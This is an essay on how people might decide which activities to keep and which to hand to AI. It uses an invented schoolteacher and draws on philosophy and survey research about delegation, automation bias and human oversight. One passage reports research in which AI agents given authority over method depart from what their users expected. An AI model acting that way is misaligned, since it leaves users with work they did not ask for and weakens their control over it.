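# Deciding Which Human Activities to Keep and Which to Hand to AI

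## The choice and the terms needed to discuss it

Deciding which human activities to keep and which to hand to artificial intelligence (AI) is a practical problem that grows as AI systems become able to do more of what people do. An activity here means anything a person does, paid or unpaid, that an AI system could do in whole or in part, such as diagnosing patients or cooking dinner. The methods for making the choice come from fields including survey research, decision analysis, moral philosophy and the study of public deliberation.

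Ana, an invented example, is a schoolteacher with a young child. She fills in her tax return once a year, marks essays in most weeks of term and reads to her child at bedtime. She writes a condolence letter when someone she knows has lost a relative, and on free evenings she plays the cello alone, adequately. Suppose that an AI system can prepare the return, mark the essays, read a story aloud in a pleasant voice, draft the letter and produce better cello music than Ana ever will. She is short of time and would like to free some up. Which of these things should she go on doing herself?

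### Why a list of machine weaknesses does not settle it

An obvious way to choose is to keep the activities that machines do badly. In 1951 the American psychologist Paul Fitts and nine co-authors, advising on the future of air-traffic control, drew up a list of eleven statements as a general guide to dividing work between people and machines. They judged that people surpassed the machines of the day at detecting very faint light or sound, perceiving patterns, improvising, storing a great deal of information for years and recalling the relevant parts, reasoning inductively (from particular cases to a general principle) and exercising judgement. Machines were better at responding quickly and with great force, doing repetitive work, holding information briefly and then erasing it, deduction and calculation, and doing many things at once. Engineers still use a rule of thumb taken from the list,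 which is to automate what the machine does better and leave the rest to the person.

By that rule, Ana would give up the arithmetic in her tax return and keep the essays and letters, which call for judgement. This would have been sensible advice in 1951, but Fitts and his colleagues warned that nobody could foresee what machines engineers would later build. They observed that no one had built a machine that reasons inductively. But machine learning, the technique behind current AI, largely draws general patterns from masses of examples.

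Later attempts to draw the boundary did no better. The economist David Autor and colleagues argued in 2003 that machines could take over "routine" tasks, which people can spell out in explicit rules, but not tasks that rest on tacit knowledge. Daniel Susskind, in *What will remain for people to do*, cites the collapse of that distinction as his main example of why drawing fixed lines has "proven to be misguided". He prefers to assume that machines will keep encroaching on human tasks, gradually and in no predictable order. The evidence from 2026 fits his assumption. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) takes it as established that AI agents, which plan and carry out a series of steps on a user's behalf, can book travel and complete online payments. *Babysitting AI Agents* (October 2026) describes users who leave much of the choice about how to do a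 task to the agent, including a good deal of the improvising that Fitts's group reserved for people.

The lists therefore go out of date, but even an accurate, current list would not answer Ana's question, because it compares performance and she is asking who should do the work. Fitts's group could move easily from the comparison to a recommendation because they had an agreed aim. Air-traffic control exists to land aircraft safely and without delay, so whoever does that better has a strong claim to the job. Ana's bedtime reading has no agreed aim. If the aim is for a child to fall asleep having heard a story well read, the machine may do it better, but Ana may well think that this aim leaves out most of the point.

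Even when everyone agrees on the aim, it can make sense to choose the worse performer. Susskind mentions robots that fold laundry more productively than people do but cost so much that hiring a cleaner still makes more sense. He also borrows the idea of comparative advantage from the theory of international trade. If Lionel Messi were secretly the world's fastest knitter, he should still play football, because each hour of knitting would take an hour away from something far more valuable. The same reasoning applies to Ana. She may mark essays slightly better than any AI system, and be much better than any system at noticing, in conversation, why a pupil is stuck. If marking takes up the time she would spend on those conversations, she has a reason to hand it to an AI system even though she does it better.

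In chess, by contrast, people have kept an activity that machines do better. When the IBM computer Deep Blue beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, Kasparov wondered whether people would go on playing. For a time he placed his hopes in teams of one human and one machine, but Susskind doubts that the human partner now contributes anything. People kept playing, and by the end of 2022 the *New York Times* was reporting that chess was more popular than at any time since 1972. Chess is weak evidence about tax returns, because most chess moves affect little beyond the game, while a mistake on Ana's return costs her money. But it is enough to refute the general rule that whoever performs better should do the job.

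### What there is to hand over

Delegation means handing AI some or all of an activity's execution, supervision or final decision. Execution is doing the work. Supervision is watching and checking it, with the power to step in. The final decision is the act that commits somebody, such as filing a tax return, releasing a grade or posting a letter.

Other researchers divide delegation slightly differently, but they agree that there is more than one thing to hand over. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), by three researchers at Google DeepMind, says that delegation involves allocating a task and transferring authority, responsibility and accountability. It treats a delegate's freedom and the monitoring it receives as separate matters, so a system may have a lot of freedom under close monitoring, or very little freedom and hardly any monitoring. Wheeler and colleagues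 describe a configuration of execution, collaboration, leadership and authority, and the Americans they surveyed often wanted to hand over the work but keep the power to approve it.

Ana's marking shows how many arrangements lie between keeping and handing over.

| Arrangement | Who marks | Who checks | Who decides the grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ana keeps everything | Ana | Ana | Ana |
| AI acts as second reader | Ana | AI | Ana |
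| AI proposes marks | AI | Ana, on every essay or a sample | Ana |
| AI grades, Ana hears complaints | AI | Ana, when a pupil objects | AI, unless Ana overrules it |
| Ana hands over everything | AI | AI | AI |

Other combinations are possible. Three parts with two candidates for each give eight, and there are more if Ana splits the marking into correcting the spelling, commenting on the argument and judging the whole, so "keep or hand over" is rarely a yes-or-no choice. People tend to forget the arrangement in the second row, where Ana does the work and the machine monitors her. Fitts's group favoured this arrangement for safety in air-traffic control. They thought people were poor monitors, liable to boredom and inattention when they have little to do, and recommended as a rule that machines should monitor people.

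Tomašev and colleagues list features of a task that partly determine which arrangement suits it. One is reversibility. Ana can discard a draft of a condolence letter, but she cannot take the letter back once the widow has read it, so posting it calls for more care than drafting it. Another is verifiability, or how easily someone can check the result. Ana can compare the figures on a tax return with her payslips, but she cannot easily check a comment on an essay without reading the essay, which is a fair part of the marking. A third is how far success is a matter of preference. There is no correct condolence letter to compare a draft with, and an AI system could write a suitable one only with repeated guidance from Ana about what she wants to say to the widow.

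The scope of the request matters too. If Ana asks the system to underline every misspelt word, she hands over little besides labour, but "Mark these" also hands over many small decisions, such as whether an original but untidy argument deserves more than a neat and dull one. *Babysitting AI Agents* identifies this as a source of trouble, because the more authority over method users give away, the more room an agent has to depart from what they expected. Ana may keep the final decision on every grade and still find that the system has already decided what counts as a good essay.

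Final decisions can also become empty when there is too much to review. Suppose Ana has three classes of thirty. The system returns ninety marked essays within minutes, and she must release the grades half an hour later, which gives her twenty seconds per essay. The Straits Times' *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI* describes the same problem in offices and in war, where AI speeds up work that humans must still review. Many people also trust a machine even after a warning, a tendency psychologists call automation bias. In an experiment at Volvo Cars, almost 30 per cent of participants let a semi-autonomous car drive straight into an object on the road. That figure does not apply to Ana, who has half an hour where a driver has seconds, but the tendency has appeared in many settings.

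When such an arrangement fails, people usually blame the person who signed. In 2019 the researcher Madeleine Clare Elish called that person's position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. If a parent complains about an absurd grade, Ana has to answer for it, though she looked at the essay for only twenty seconds. Aviation has found partial remedies. The Straits Times points to airlines that train pilots in how their automation can fail and encourage them to fly by hand now and then. Ana could similarly mark ten of the ninety essays herself before she looks at the machine's grades. This would keep her in practice and show her how far her grades differ from the machine's, but it would take up some of the time she hoped to save.

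### What Ana values, and what counts as evidence of it

Once Ana knows which activities she could hand over, she still has to work out what she cares about in each. Something has instrumental value when it is worth having because of what it leads to, and final value when it is worth having for its own sake. Her tax return probably has only instrumental value, while playing the cello has almost entirely final value. Bedtime reading has both, since it builds the child's vocabulary and Ana also enjoys it for its own sake. Many writers, including Susskind, call final value "intrinsic" and connect this distinction with a second one, between the outcome of a task and the process of doing it. The two distinctions overlap but don't match exactly. For example, the process of marking has instrumental value because it shows Ana what her class has failed to understand, which she would miss if she received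 only the finished grades.

Value elicitation is any structured way of getting people to express what matters to them, from a questionnaire to a long interview. Much of what it produces is stated preferences, which are what people say they would choose, as opposed to what others see them choose. Ana might say that she would never let a machine write a condolence letter, then send one drafted by an AI system when a colleague's father dies during exam season. Her statement and her conduct are both evidence about her values, and neither automatically overrides the other. She may have discovered that she minds less than she thought, or she may just have been tired.

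Some of Ana's opinions deserve more weight than others. A considered judgement is a judgement about a case that a person makes calmly, with the relevant information and with some confidence. Her settled view that a grieving friend should hear from her in her own words might qualify, but her irritation at eleven at night with forty essays to go does not. Reflective equilibrium is the state a person reaches by adjusting their judgements and principles until they support one another. If Ana holds that anything meant to comfort must come entirely from her, but sees nothing wrong with letting software correct her spelling in a condolence letter, she has not reached it and will have to revise either the principle or the judgement.

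### Who is deciding

So far Ana has been deciding for herself. She alone has authority over the choice about the cello. The choice about bedtime reading is also hers, but it affects her child, just as the choice about the letter affects the bereaved friend.

Marking is different again, because Ana marks as a member of a profession. Teaching is a practice, meaning a shared activity with its own standards of excellence, like medicine, chess and cooking. A profession can decide what its members owe to the people they serve, and a community or an organisation can make similar rules for its members. According to The Straits Times, Amazon reportedly requires junior and mid-level software engineers to get a more senior engineer's approval for changes made with AI help. A school could require teachers to read every essay that counts towards a final grade, and Ana would then have to read them whatever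 she thought of the machine's marking.

A state decides for everyone, including those who disagree, and can enforce its decisions. It might forbid AI from grading public exams or require a named person to take responsibility for each result. Public debate about autonomous weapons already centers on one such decision, whether humans must keep control over them.

The reasons needed to justify a decision depend on who is making it. Susskind distinguishes people's preference that a human do something from their belief that a human ought to do it, and admits that the line can be unclear in practice. The distinction hardly matters when Ana is deciding only for herself. She may keep playing the cello because she likes it, and she doesn't have to justify that to anyone. A school that makes all its teachers read essays themselves needs more justification than the head's preference, and a government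 that restricts what citizens may delegate needs reasons it can offer to those who would rather use AI.

The methods for reaching a decision fit together in a rough sequence. Someone first finds out what is at stake in an activity, including the benefits that come from doing it rather than from its result. Then they ask the people concerned what matters to them and test the answers, which may change with the wording of the question or a little more information. They try to make the judgements that hold up consistent with one another and with general principles. Where they can, they try an arrangement for a limited period before settling on it, and where the decision binds more than one person, they have to reach agreement with others. In practice, people repeat these steps several times, because a trial or an argument with a colleague often brings up something the first round of questions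 missed. Two difficulties affect every step. People often do not know what they value until someone asks, and may make up an answer on the spot. Delegation can also change the values on which the decision is based. If AI marks every essay for a year, Ana may care much less about marking than she does now, and it will be hard to say whether the year informed her judgement or only changed it.

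## What an activity is worth apart from its result

Before Ana decides what to hand over, she needs to know what she would lose. To find out, she can imagine an AI system that gives her the same result she gets now, or a better one, with no mistakes, expense or effort, and ask whether anything would be missing.

A person deciding whether to hand an activity to AI must first define its result as something that could exist whoever produced it, such as a correct tax return or a child who has heard a good story. Otherwise she could justify keeping any activity by definition, for instance by saying that the result of bedtime reading is that she has read to her child. She then supposes that a system delivers the result and asks what she would miss. Many activities also have useful by-products, such as what a teacher learns about her class from marking, which a system could tell her in a one-page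 report. So she supposes that the system delivers the by-products too, and asks again. Whatever she would still miss has final value for her.

Ana's answers, which another teacher might not share, could look like this.

| Activity | Result | By-product, also delivered | What she still misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax return | A correct return, on time | A clear account of her finances | Nothing |
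| Marking | Fair grades, useful comments | A report on what the class got wrong | Having read and judged the work herself |
| Bedtime reading | A story well read | A wider vocabulary | Half an hour with her child |
| Condolence letter | A fitting letter | Help with finding the right words | Having written it |
| Cello | Better music than hers | Relaxation after work | Playing |

She should treat these answers as tentative. Some may reflect mere attachment to what she already does. The same doubt applies to people's answers about whether they would use Robert Nozick's "experience machine", an imaginary device that gives its users any experience they want. A loss is also only one reason to keep an activity, and the reasons to hand it over may outweigh it.

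### What the doer gets from doing it

Ana's cello playing is the easiest case. In the *Metaphysics*, Aristotle separates processes that aim at an end beyond themselves, such as building a house, from activities that already contain their end, such as seeing, understanding and living well. Someone building a house has not yet built it, and stops building once it stands, whereas someone seeing a thing has already seen it. Ana's playing belongs with seeing, at least when she is not rehearsing for anything, because she gets what she sat down for while she plays. Better music from a loudspeaker would not give her more of it. Marking is more like building, since she does it to finish the pile and is glad when she does. But Aristotle's distinction does not tell her which complete activities deserve her evenings, because watching television is also complete in itself.

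Alasdair MacIntyre's *After Virtue* (1981) distinguishes between the external and internal goods of a practice. MacIntyre imagines teaching chess to a child who has no interest in the game but wants candy, so he gives the child candy for playing and more for winning. As long as the child cares only about the candy, it has every reason to cheat. With luck, it later comes to care about the particular analytical skill and strategic imagination that chess offers, and from then on cheating would defeat the purpose. MacIntyre calls candy, money and prestige external goods because people can get them in other ways. Internal goods come only from taking part in a practice and trying to meet its standards. If an AI system chose the child's moves, the child could still win plenty of candy but would miss the internal goods of chess.

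MacIntyre adds that only people with experience of a practice can judge its internal goods, so the same-result test can mislead anyone without that experience. A neighbour who has never played an instrument may apply it to Ana's cello playing and wrongly conclude that nothing would be missing. MacIntyre also counts architecture and farming as practices, but not bricklaying or planting turnips. A machine can therefore take over a task while people continue the practice, though his distinction doesn't settle how many tasks machines can take over before the practice is lost too.

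People play chess partly because it is hard. Bernard Suits, in *The Grasshopper* (1978), defined playing a game as the voluntary attempt to overcome unnecessary obstacles. *The Virtual Utopia*, an entry in the online You On AI Field Guide, illustrates the definition with golf. A golfer could walk to the hole and drop the ball in, but accepts the clubs and the distance because they make the activity worth doing. A machine that puts balls in holes would not give golfers what they want. Suits's definition also fits activities that were once necessary. If software does tax returns for free, a person who still does the sums by hand for fun is playing something close to a game.

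Gwen Bradford's *Achievement* (2015) extends the point to obstacles that nobody chose. On her account, an achievement is a difficult process that competently brings about some outcome, and part of its value lies in the exercise of will that the difficulty requires. A climber and a helicopter passenger reach the same summit, but only the climber has achieved much. Difficulty can't be all that counts, however, because Ana wouldn't make her tax return a great achievement by doing it in Roman numerals.

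Bedtime reading is neither difficult nor much of a game. Albert Borgmann's *Technology and the Character of Contemporary Life* (1984) comes closer to explaining its value. Borgmann compares a wood-burning stove with central heating. Both warm the house, but the stove also gave the household a place to gather and gave its members jobs, from cutting the wood to filling the woodbox. Central heating supplies warmth without anyone having to work for it. Borgmann uses the term "focal practices" for activities that keep something like the stove at the centre of people's lives, and his examples include the carefully prepared family meal. A storybook can play the same role for Ana and her child. They keep most of that if they lie in bed together listening to the system read, but lose nearly all of it if the system reads while Ana washes up. Borgmann's picture of the stove is rosy, however. Somebody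 had to cut the wood in January whether or not they felt like it, and many families were happy to be rid of the chore.

### What other people lose

Ana's friend may lose something too. Suppose the AI system writes exactly the letter that Ana would have written. The widow would normally take such a letter as a sign that Ana had sat down and thought about her for half an hour. If she doesn't know that the AI system wrote it, she will be mistaken about Ana. She may still be grateful even if she knows, since people have long sent printed cards with verses by strangers. So Ana can send words she didn't write, as long as she has given the widow some real attention.

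Boyd's *Offloading Ourselves*, the founding document of a council on AI ethics at the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, gives two examples of someone learning that AI did the work. In one, a churchgoer notices that a sermon was learned but flat, asks the pastor what was different and hears that AI wrote it during a busy week. This doesn't test whether the activity matters apart from its result, because the sermon was worse. The other example is a better test. A listener is moved by a lecture, and when she goes to thank the teacher, he says that ChatGPT wrote it. Would that change anything? Boyd treats gut reactions to such cases as a place to start thinking and concedes that they may provoke more than they prove. Boyd's main worry is about the teacher, who becomes wiser by preparing lectures and may not if he stops. That wisdom is an important by-product of the preparation,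 but the listener seems disappointed because she thought she was learning from someone who understood what he was saying.

In marking, understanding is tied to responsibility. Boyd discusses AI systems that identify military targets. The person who approves each strike reportedly has too little time to check the target, much like Ana with her ninety essays. Boyd says that an error rate of 0.1 per cent would be far better than one of 10 per cent, but that somebody would still have to answer for the decision, and it is unclear who could. The stakes in Ana's classroom are much lower, but a pupil who asks why she got a C has a similar complaint if Ana can only read out the system's explanation. Mensch and Ochasi, in *Moral Enquiry Meets Artificial Intelligence*, argue that people who make moral decisions with AI may also come to feel less responsible for them. Their argument is mostly theoretical,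 and the interview study they rely on covered the developers of such systems rather than their users.

We want people to be answerable for their work partly because it makes them take more care, and perfect results would remove that reason. A sceptic can reply that this is the only reason, but the pupil would still want her essay read by someone she can argue with.

### Reasons to hand it over

The same-result test measures only what is lost by handing an activity to AI, so on its own it favours keeping everything. But Ana has little time in the evenings, and she spends much of it on drudgery.

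In *Buying time promotes happiness*, Whillans, Dunn and colleagues (2017) surveyed more than 6,000 adults in the United States, Canada, Denmark and the Netherlands. Those who paid others to do their chores reported greater life satisfaction, even after controlling for income, according to *New research*, a release on the study from UBC's Department of Psychology. Contented people may be more willing to hire cleaners, so the researchers also ran an experiment. They gave 60 working adults in Vancouver 40 Canadian dollars to spend on saving time one weekend, and another 40 to spend on a material purchase on a different weekend. To save time, some paid for cleaning, and one woman hired a neighbourhood boy to run errands. Material purchases included clothes, a board game and "fancy wine". Participants reported a better mood after buying time than after buying things.

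Few people seem to expect this. In *Want to be happier?* (Los Angeles Times, 2017), Whillans and Dunn report that only 2 per cent of another 98 working adults said they would spend a spare 40 dollars on saving time. Almost half of the 850 millionaires they surveyed paid nobody to do the tasks they disliked. Guilt may be one reason more people don't pay to save time. In the doctoral thesis *Exchanging cents for seconds* (2017), Whillans writes that guilt can undermine the benefit of buying time.

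Later studies of buying time are less encouraging. *Are the benefits of prosocial spending and buying time moderated by age* (Lok and Dunn, 2022) analysed a survey of 15,545 Americans who had applied for loans from one company. People who bought time were about a tenth of a standard deviation happier than people who did not, roughly half the gap between people who had recently given to charity and people who had not. *Alleviating time poverty among the working poor* (Whillans and West, 2022) reports a much tougher trial with 1,070 working women in Kibera, a slum in Nairobi. For three weeks, some women received vouchers for cooking or cleaning services, some received cash of equal value and some received nothing. The vouchers reduced the women's unpaid work, but well-being rose about equally in all three groups. The data were 41 times more likely if the type of help had no effect on well-being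 than if it had one.

None of these studies involved AI, and the Vancouver experiment compared free time with shopping, over a weekend. Together they give modest support for handing over tasks that people dislike, but they provide little evidence about tasks people have mixed feelings about. According to Harvard Magazine's *Cashing Out For Happiness*, the most popular time-saving purchase in Vancouver was take-out food, which replaces the cooking that Borgmann wanted at the centre of family life. Both the buyers and Borgmann can be right, because cooking dinner may be a chore on some days and a focal practice on others.

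Delegation also helps people who could not do the activity at all. With AI, a father who reads badly can give his child a story every night, and a woman who has just moved to a new country can send a condolence letter in a language she barely writes. The same-result test is misleading here because it compares the machine's work with the person's own. Without AI, there would be no story and no letter, so neither parent nor letter writer loses much by using it.

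The value of the time saved depends on how it is used. Whillans and Dunn describe a pilot scheme at Stanford's medical school that rewarded doctors with vouchers for meals, laundry and housecleaning. One doctor was pleased to rest at night in a clean home, and also to "accomplish work for Stanford in a timely manner". Whillans warns in Harvard Magazine that people get used to buying time and enjoy it less, and she suggests deliberately filling the saved hour with something they would otherwise miss. If Ana hands over her marking in order to talk to pupils who are stuck, she should put those conversations in her diary, or she may spend the hour on email.

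### The achievement gap

Much of Ana's marking is paid work, and she cannot always choose what replaces it. The philosophers John Danaher and Sven Nyholm argued in 2021 that automation may leave people with jobs that give them less to be proud of. They used the term "achievement gaps" for situations where people lose the chance to achieve something. Adapting Bradford's account, they judge an achievement by the value of what a person produces, how far the result is due to her rather than to luck, how much effort or time it took, and whether she acted voluntarily. They think automation weakens all of these except the last.

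How much AI weakens a person's claim to an achievement depends on the role that remains. Danaher and Nyholm distinguish people who direct machines, people who maintain them and people who follow instructions from them. An Amazon warehouse worker who walks a route chosen by an algorithm contributes effort but little judgement. Directing a machine leaves more room for achievement, though even the designers of AlphaGo did not work out the moves their program used to beat the world's best Go players. Extra effort elsewhere does not necessarily make up for the loss. A driver who works longer hours because an app has pushed down pay has spent more effort without achieving more. When AI proposes marks and Ana approves them, the grades are as valuable as before, but she has contributed less to them and has less reason to be proud.

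Scripter (2024), in *The achievement gap thesis reconsidered*, finds two claims in this argument. The weak one is that some gaps will appear. The strong one is that work as a whole will offer fewer achievements. Scripter points out that the strong claim requires Danaher and Nyholm to show that automation removes more opportunities than it creates, which they haven't done. Scripter also thinks that workers who take orders from machines have mainly lost autonomy, which is a different problem from losing achievements. These objections are fair against a forecast about the whole economy, but they matter less to Ana, because a new achievement for a software engineer in another city doesn't fill a gap in her own job. Scripter also reports Sebastian Knell and Markus Rüther's related idea of "striving gaps". If a machine will produce the result anyway, people lose the chance to try seriously to achieve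 it, as well as the credit for success.

### Whether games can replace work that people needed

Danaher and Nyholm suggest that people might look for achievement outside work. Danaher had already taken that idea much further in *Automation and utopia*, where he argues that work makes most people miserable and that we should welcome its end. Freed from want, people could invent and play games and explore virtual worlds. In an essay published by IEET, an institute concerned with the ethics of new technology, he builds on Suits and on Thomas Hurka, who argued that succeeding at something difficult can be good even when the goal is trivial. Danaher admits that a life of games offers a different kind of flourishing from the traditional one, but his *In Defence of the Post-Work Future* claims that it can still satisfy our demands for meaning and purpose.

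Bostrom's *Deep Utopia* considers a harder case, a "post-instrumental" world where nobody needs human effort for any practical purpose. This applies the second round of the same-result test to everything at once. Machines keep people fit while they sleep and put knowledge straight into their brains, so even exercise and study lose their usual point. Bostrom suggests that people could still have reason to do some things, for example activities worth doing for themselves, or pursuing goals they adopt in order to have something to strive for. According to Kirkus Reviews, he also observes that more people cheer a soccer goal than the eradication of a disease. This is good evidence that people can get excited about things nobody needs, but poor evidence of what those things are worth, since hardly any of those fans would choose the goal over the eradication.

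The evidence from real games is mixed. Chess became more popular after machines mastered it. But Lee Sedol, the South Korean Go champion who lost to AlphaGo in 2016, retired three years later, saying that even as number one he would not be at the top. He later said he could no longer enjoy the game. He had lost the chance to be the best, which most amateurs never had. Nobody ever needed chess or Go as people need doctors, so neither game can show what happens to an activity when people stop needing it. Sailing and hand-knitting are better examples, because people still love them as pastimes long after engines and factories took over most of the work. But a knitter whose family would otherwise be cold has a reason to finish the jumper that a hobbyist lacks.

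Suits had doubts about this himself. Near the end of *The Grasshopper* he imagines a world in which machines provide everything and people build houses and solve scientific problems as games. His hero then foresees this world's collapse. Many of the inhabitants cannot bear to think they are only playing, so they persuade themselves that hand-built houses are better than machine-built ones, and eventually ban the machines.

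Ana's cello playing passes this last test because nobody ever needed her to play. Marking fails it if the system really grades better and explains itself better, because her pupils would then get worse grading and comments just so that she could enjoy the work. She could still read their essays to find out what they think, but that isn't marking. The letter and the bedtime story keep their worth because somebody still needs them from Ana in particular. The widow wants to hear from her friend, and the child wants its mother. As long as they want that, a system with better prose or a better voice can't replace her.

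## What people say they would keep and hand over

Ana can work out for herself what she would miss, but a school or a government has to find out what many people would miss, most obviously by asking them. Brian Lubars and Chenhao Tan's *Ask Not What AI Can Do, but What AI Should Do* (2019) proposed an early framework for such questions. In Wheeler and colleagues' summary, motivation, difficulty, risk and trust together determine which tasks people will hand over. More recently, researchers have asked workers about their own jobs, AI users about their daily lives and the American public about other people's occupations.

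### Workers on their own tasks

*Future of Work with AI Agents* (Shao, Zope and colleagues, 2025) surveyed 1,500 American workers in 104 occupations and published their answers in a database called WORKBank. The survey covered 844 tasks that people can do on a computer and do at least once a month, taken from O*NET, the US Department of Labor's catalogue of what each occupation involves. Each worker described their job in a short spoken interview, confirmed that they knew the task, and thought about how much they enjoyed it and whether they might lose their job to automation. They then imagined an AI system that could do the task completely and answered the question "how much do you want it to do it for you?" from 1 (not at all) to 5 (entirely).

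For 46.1 per cent of the tasks, the average answer was above 3, which Shao and colleagues call a positive attitude to automation. That figure depends heavily on the cutoff, because 3, the middle of the scale, meant "moderately". A task with an average of 2.9 counts as one that workers don't want automated, even though they want a fair amount of help with it. Only 7 per cent of tasks averaged 4 or more, and 6 per cent averaged 2 or less.

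When workers wanted at least moderate automation of a task, their most common reason, chosen in 69 per cent of cases, was to free up time for more valuable work. They cited repetitive work in nearly half of cases, better quality about as often, and stress in a quarter. The highest score for wanting automation, 5 out of 5, came from tax preparers for scheduling appointments with clients. Near the bottom were tracing lost baggage, which ticket agents scored at 1.5, and writing stories and articles, which editors scored at 1.6. Routine work could also score low, even in creative jobs. Graphic designers gave only 1.67 to keying information into a computer to create layouts. Individual scores are uncertain because they can rest on few responses, and the survey included only ten tax preparers.

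In arts, design and media, only 17.1 per cent of tasks had a positive score. One art director was happy for AI to make the workflow less tedious, but added, "No content creation." Another would use it to summarise tasks but never to replace artists. These answers fit MacIntyre's account of internal goods, since both directors would hand over the chores around the practice and keep the practice. A simpler explanation could also be that artists fear for their income. Across all occupations, workers were less keen to automate tasks they enjoyed and tasks where they feared losing their job. Both correlations were weak (−0.28 and −0.22, where −1 is a perfect inverse relationship), and neither motive clearly outweighs the other.

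The averages also hide a great deal of disagreement. After adjusting for workers' backgrounds and attitudes, Shao and colleagues found that differences between tasks accounted for only about 5 per cent of the remaining variation in the ratings. The rest came from differences between people doing the same task, or from noise. In a subset of 238 tasks the share rose to 40 per cent, but the researchers had chosen those tasks partly because workers agreed about them. An employer who knows that payroll clerks on average want a task automated therefore knows little about whether a particular clerk wants that.

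When someone wants help with a task, it is also unclear how much of it they should still do themselves. Shao and colleagues devised the Human Agency Scale to measure this. The examples from Ana's marking are invented.

| Level | Human involvement | What it could mean for Ana's marking |
|---|---|---|
| H1 | None; the AI does the task alone | The system marks the essays and releases the grades |
| H2 | A little input | Ana supplies a marking scheme and answers the odd query |
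| H3 | An equal partnership that does better than either alone | Ana and the system both read every essay and settle differences |
| H4 | The AI needs human input to succeed | The system checks the language, and Ana judges the argument |
| H5 | The AI cannot work without continuous involvement | Ana directs the system line by line |

H3 was the most common choice in 47 of the 104 occupations, and H5 was the most common only among editors. On nearly half the tasks, workers chose a higher level of human involvement than a panel of 52 AI experts thought necessary. Shao and colleagues interpret this as workers wanting to stay more involved than the technology requires. But they asked how much collaboration "would be needed to complete this task effectively", not how much workers wanted. A worker who wants to hand over a task but expects the AI to do it badly should answer H5. Some of the gap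 may therefore exist only because workers and AI experts disagree about what AI can do.

The experts also rated to what extent the AI of early 2025 could do each task. Combining these ratings with the workers' wishes sorts the tasks into four zones.

| | AI can do it | AI cannot yet do it |
|---|---|---|
| Workers want it automated | "Green Light", 43% of tasks | "R&D Opportunity", 13% |
| Workers do not | "Red Light", 32% | "Low Priority", 13% |

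Companies can automate tasks in the Green Light zone with workers' approval. They could also automate tasks in the Red Light zone but should be careful, because the people doing that work would rather they didn't. The top row adds up to 56 per cent, compared with the 46.1 per cent with a positive score, so the zones must use a lower cut-off for how much workers want automation.

Shao and colleagues also matched the tasks with start-ups backed by Y Combinator, a Californian investor, and were troubled that 41 per cent of the matches fell in the two zones where workers don't want automation. That is slightly below those zones' 44 per cent share of the tasks, so the start-ups seem indifferent to workers' wishes rather than opposed to them. AI has improved a great deal since the experts gave their ratings. Many tasks have probably moved from the right-hand column to the left, and the Red Light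 zone will have grown unless workers have changed their minds too.

### AI users on the rest of their lives

Most of what Ana is thinking of handing over isn't paid work. Between April and July 2026, Wheeler and colleagues asked 289 American adults a very similar question about a set of 45 situations, which came from nine areas of life and included booking a flight, keeping a journal and tracking medication. Each person considered one random situation from each area. They imagined an AI system that could do the task completely and said how much of it they would want the system to do, from none (0) to all (4).

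| Area of life | Average amount people would hand over (0–4) |
|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 |
| Communication | 2.37 |
| Learning and skills | 2.26 |
| Household | 2.09 |
| Personal finance | 2.07 |
| Work | 1.96 |
| Medicine and physical health | 1.95 |
| Creative work | 1.93 |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 |

Mental health differs clearly from the other areas, and people wanted AI to do nothing in almost a third of those situations. The other eight areas are within half a point of one another, so their exact order shouldn't matter much. Averages can also hide disagreement. In personal finance, 19 per cent of answers were "none" and 17 per cent were "the entire amount", so a bank that designed its service for the average customer would suit neither group.

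The table is a poor guide to any single activity because one area can include very different activities. Communication, which is near the top, covers both Ana's condolence letter and arranging an appointment. People may also want to hand something over without caring much about being rid of it. Travel came first, but the typical respondent would pay only $5 for a one-off service that handled a travel task, compared with $15 for a work task.

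Wheeler and colleagues then tested which factors predicted wanting to hand over more, holding the others constant. Trust in the AI was the strongest predictor. Moving from no trust to complete trust on a five-point scale went with nearly two points more automation. People who had used AI for a task before also wanted to hand over more of it. Using AI may have made them more willing, or they may have tried it because they were already willing. People who worried that automation would make their lives "less exciting or fulfilling" wanted less of it. This effect was reliable but small, with a move from no worry to extreme worry going with about a third of a point less automation.

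The survey does not support the conclusion that people care far more about whether AI works than about what they lose by using it, partly because of how one question was worded. Wheeler and colleagues found no link between automation and a task's importance to a person's "long-term well-being or identity", but well-being and identity are different things. Managing medication affects well-being a great deal and may have nothing to do with identity. The question also concerned the *results* of the task, while people's sense of who they are may depend on doing it. Ana could truthfully answer that the results of her cello playing hardly matter to her, and still count playing as part of who she is.

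The evidence that people want to keep approval is thinner than the paper's conclusions suggest. Wheeler and colleagues asked everyone who wanted at least a little automation to describe how the AI should do the task. One person wanted it to find a time for an appointment but "ask for my approval before confirming". About a quarter of the usable answers wanted the AI to help with some of the work and do some on its own, but only 8.8 per cent explicitly kept a right to review, approve or override. Many others may have taken that right for granted, since the researchers didn't ask directly who should have the final say. The answers also leave out people who wanted no automation, who are the most likely to want control.

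These respondents were unusually comfortable with AI. All of them had used it, more than half used a chatbot at least daily, and 62 per cent viewed the technology positively. The wider public is warier. Wheeler and colleagues cite a 2025 Pew Research Center poll in which half of American adults were more concerned than excited about AI in everyday life, and most wanted more say in how it is used in their own lives. Because trust and automation are so closely linked, a survey of the whole public would probably find less willingness to delegate. The ranking might still be the same, since people who distrust AI in general may distrust it least for tasks such as making a packing list.

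### The public on other people's jobs

People may want to keep an activity human for different reasons. Ana might refuse to let AI mark essays because it misjudges original arguments. This is a performance objection, and a better system should change her mind. Or she might object on principle, because she thinks a pupil is owed a human reader however well a machine marks.

Simon Friis and James Riley of Harvard tried to tell the two apart in *Performance or Principle* (2025). According to the Harvard Business School AI Institute's *Drawing the Line on AI Usage in the Workplace*, they surveyed 2,357 American adults about 940 occupations. Respondents rated each occupation in their sample twice, first considering AI as it was and then imagining AI that did the job better than people and at lower cost. The public supported automating 30 per cent of occupations in the first case and 58 per cent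 in the second. The survey applied the same-result test from the previous section to whole occupations.

Friis and Riley also measured how far people thought using AI in an occupation was wrong in itself, on a scale from 1 to 7. *Are some applications of AI repugnant?* (2026), a blog post that reproduces some of the scores, gives clergy the highest score, 5.91, just ahead of childcare workers. Family therapists, administrative judges and athletes also scored above 5.5, while file clerks scored lowest, at 2.17. People still considered about 12 per cent of occupations off limits to AI, however good it was supposed to be.

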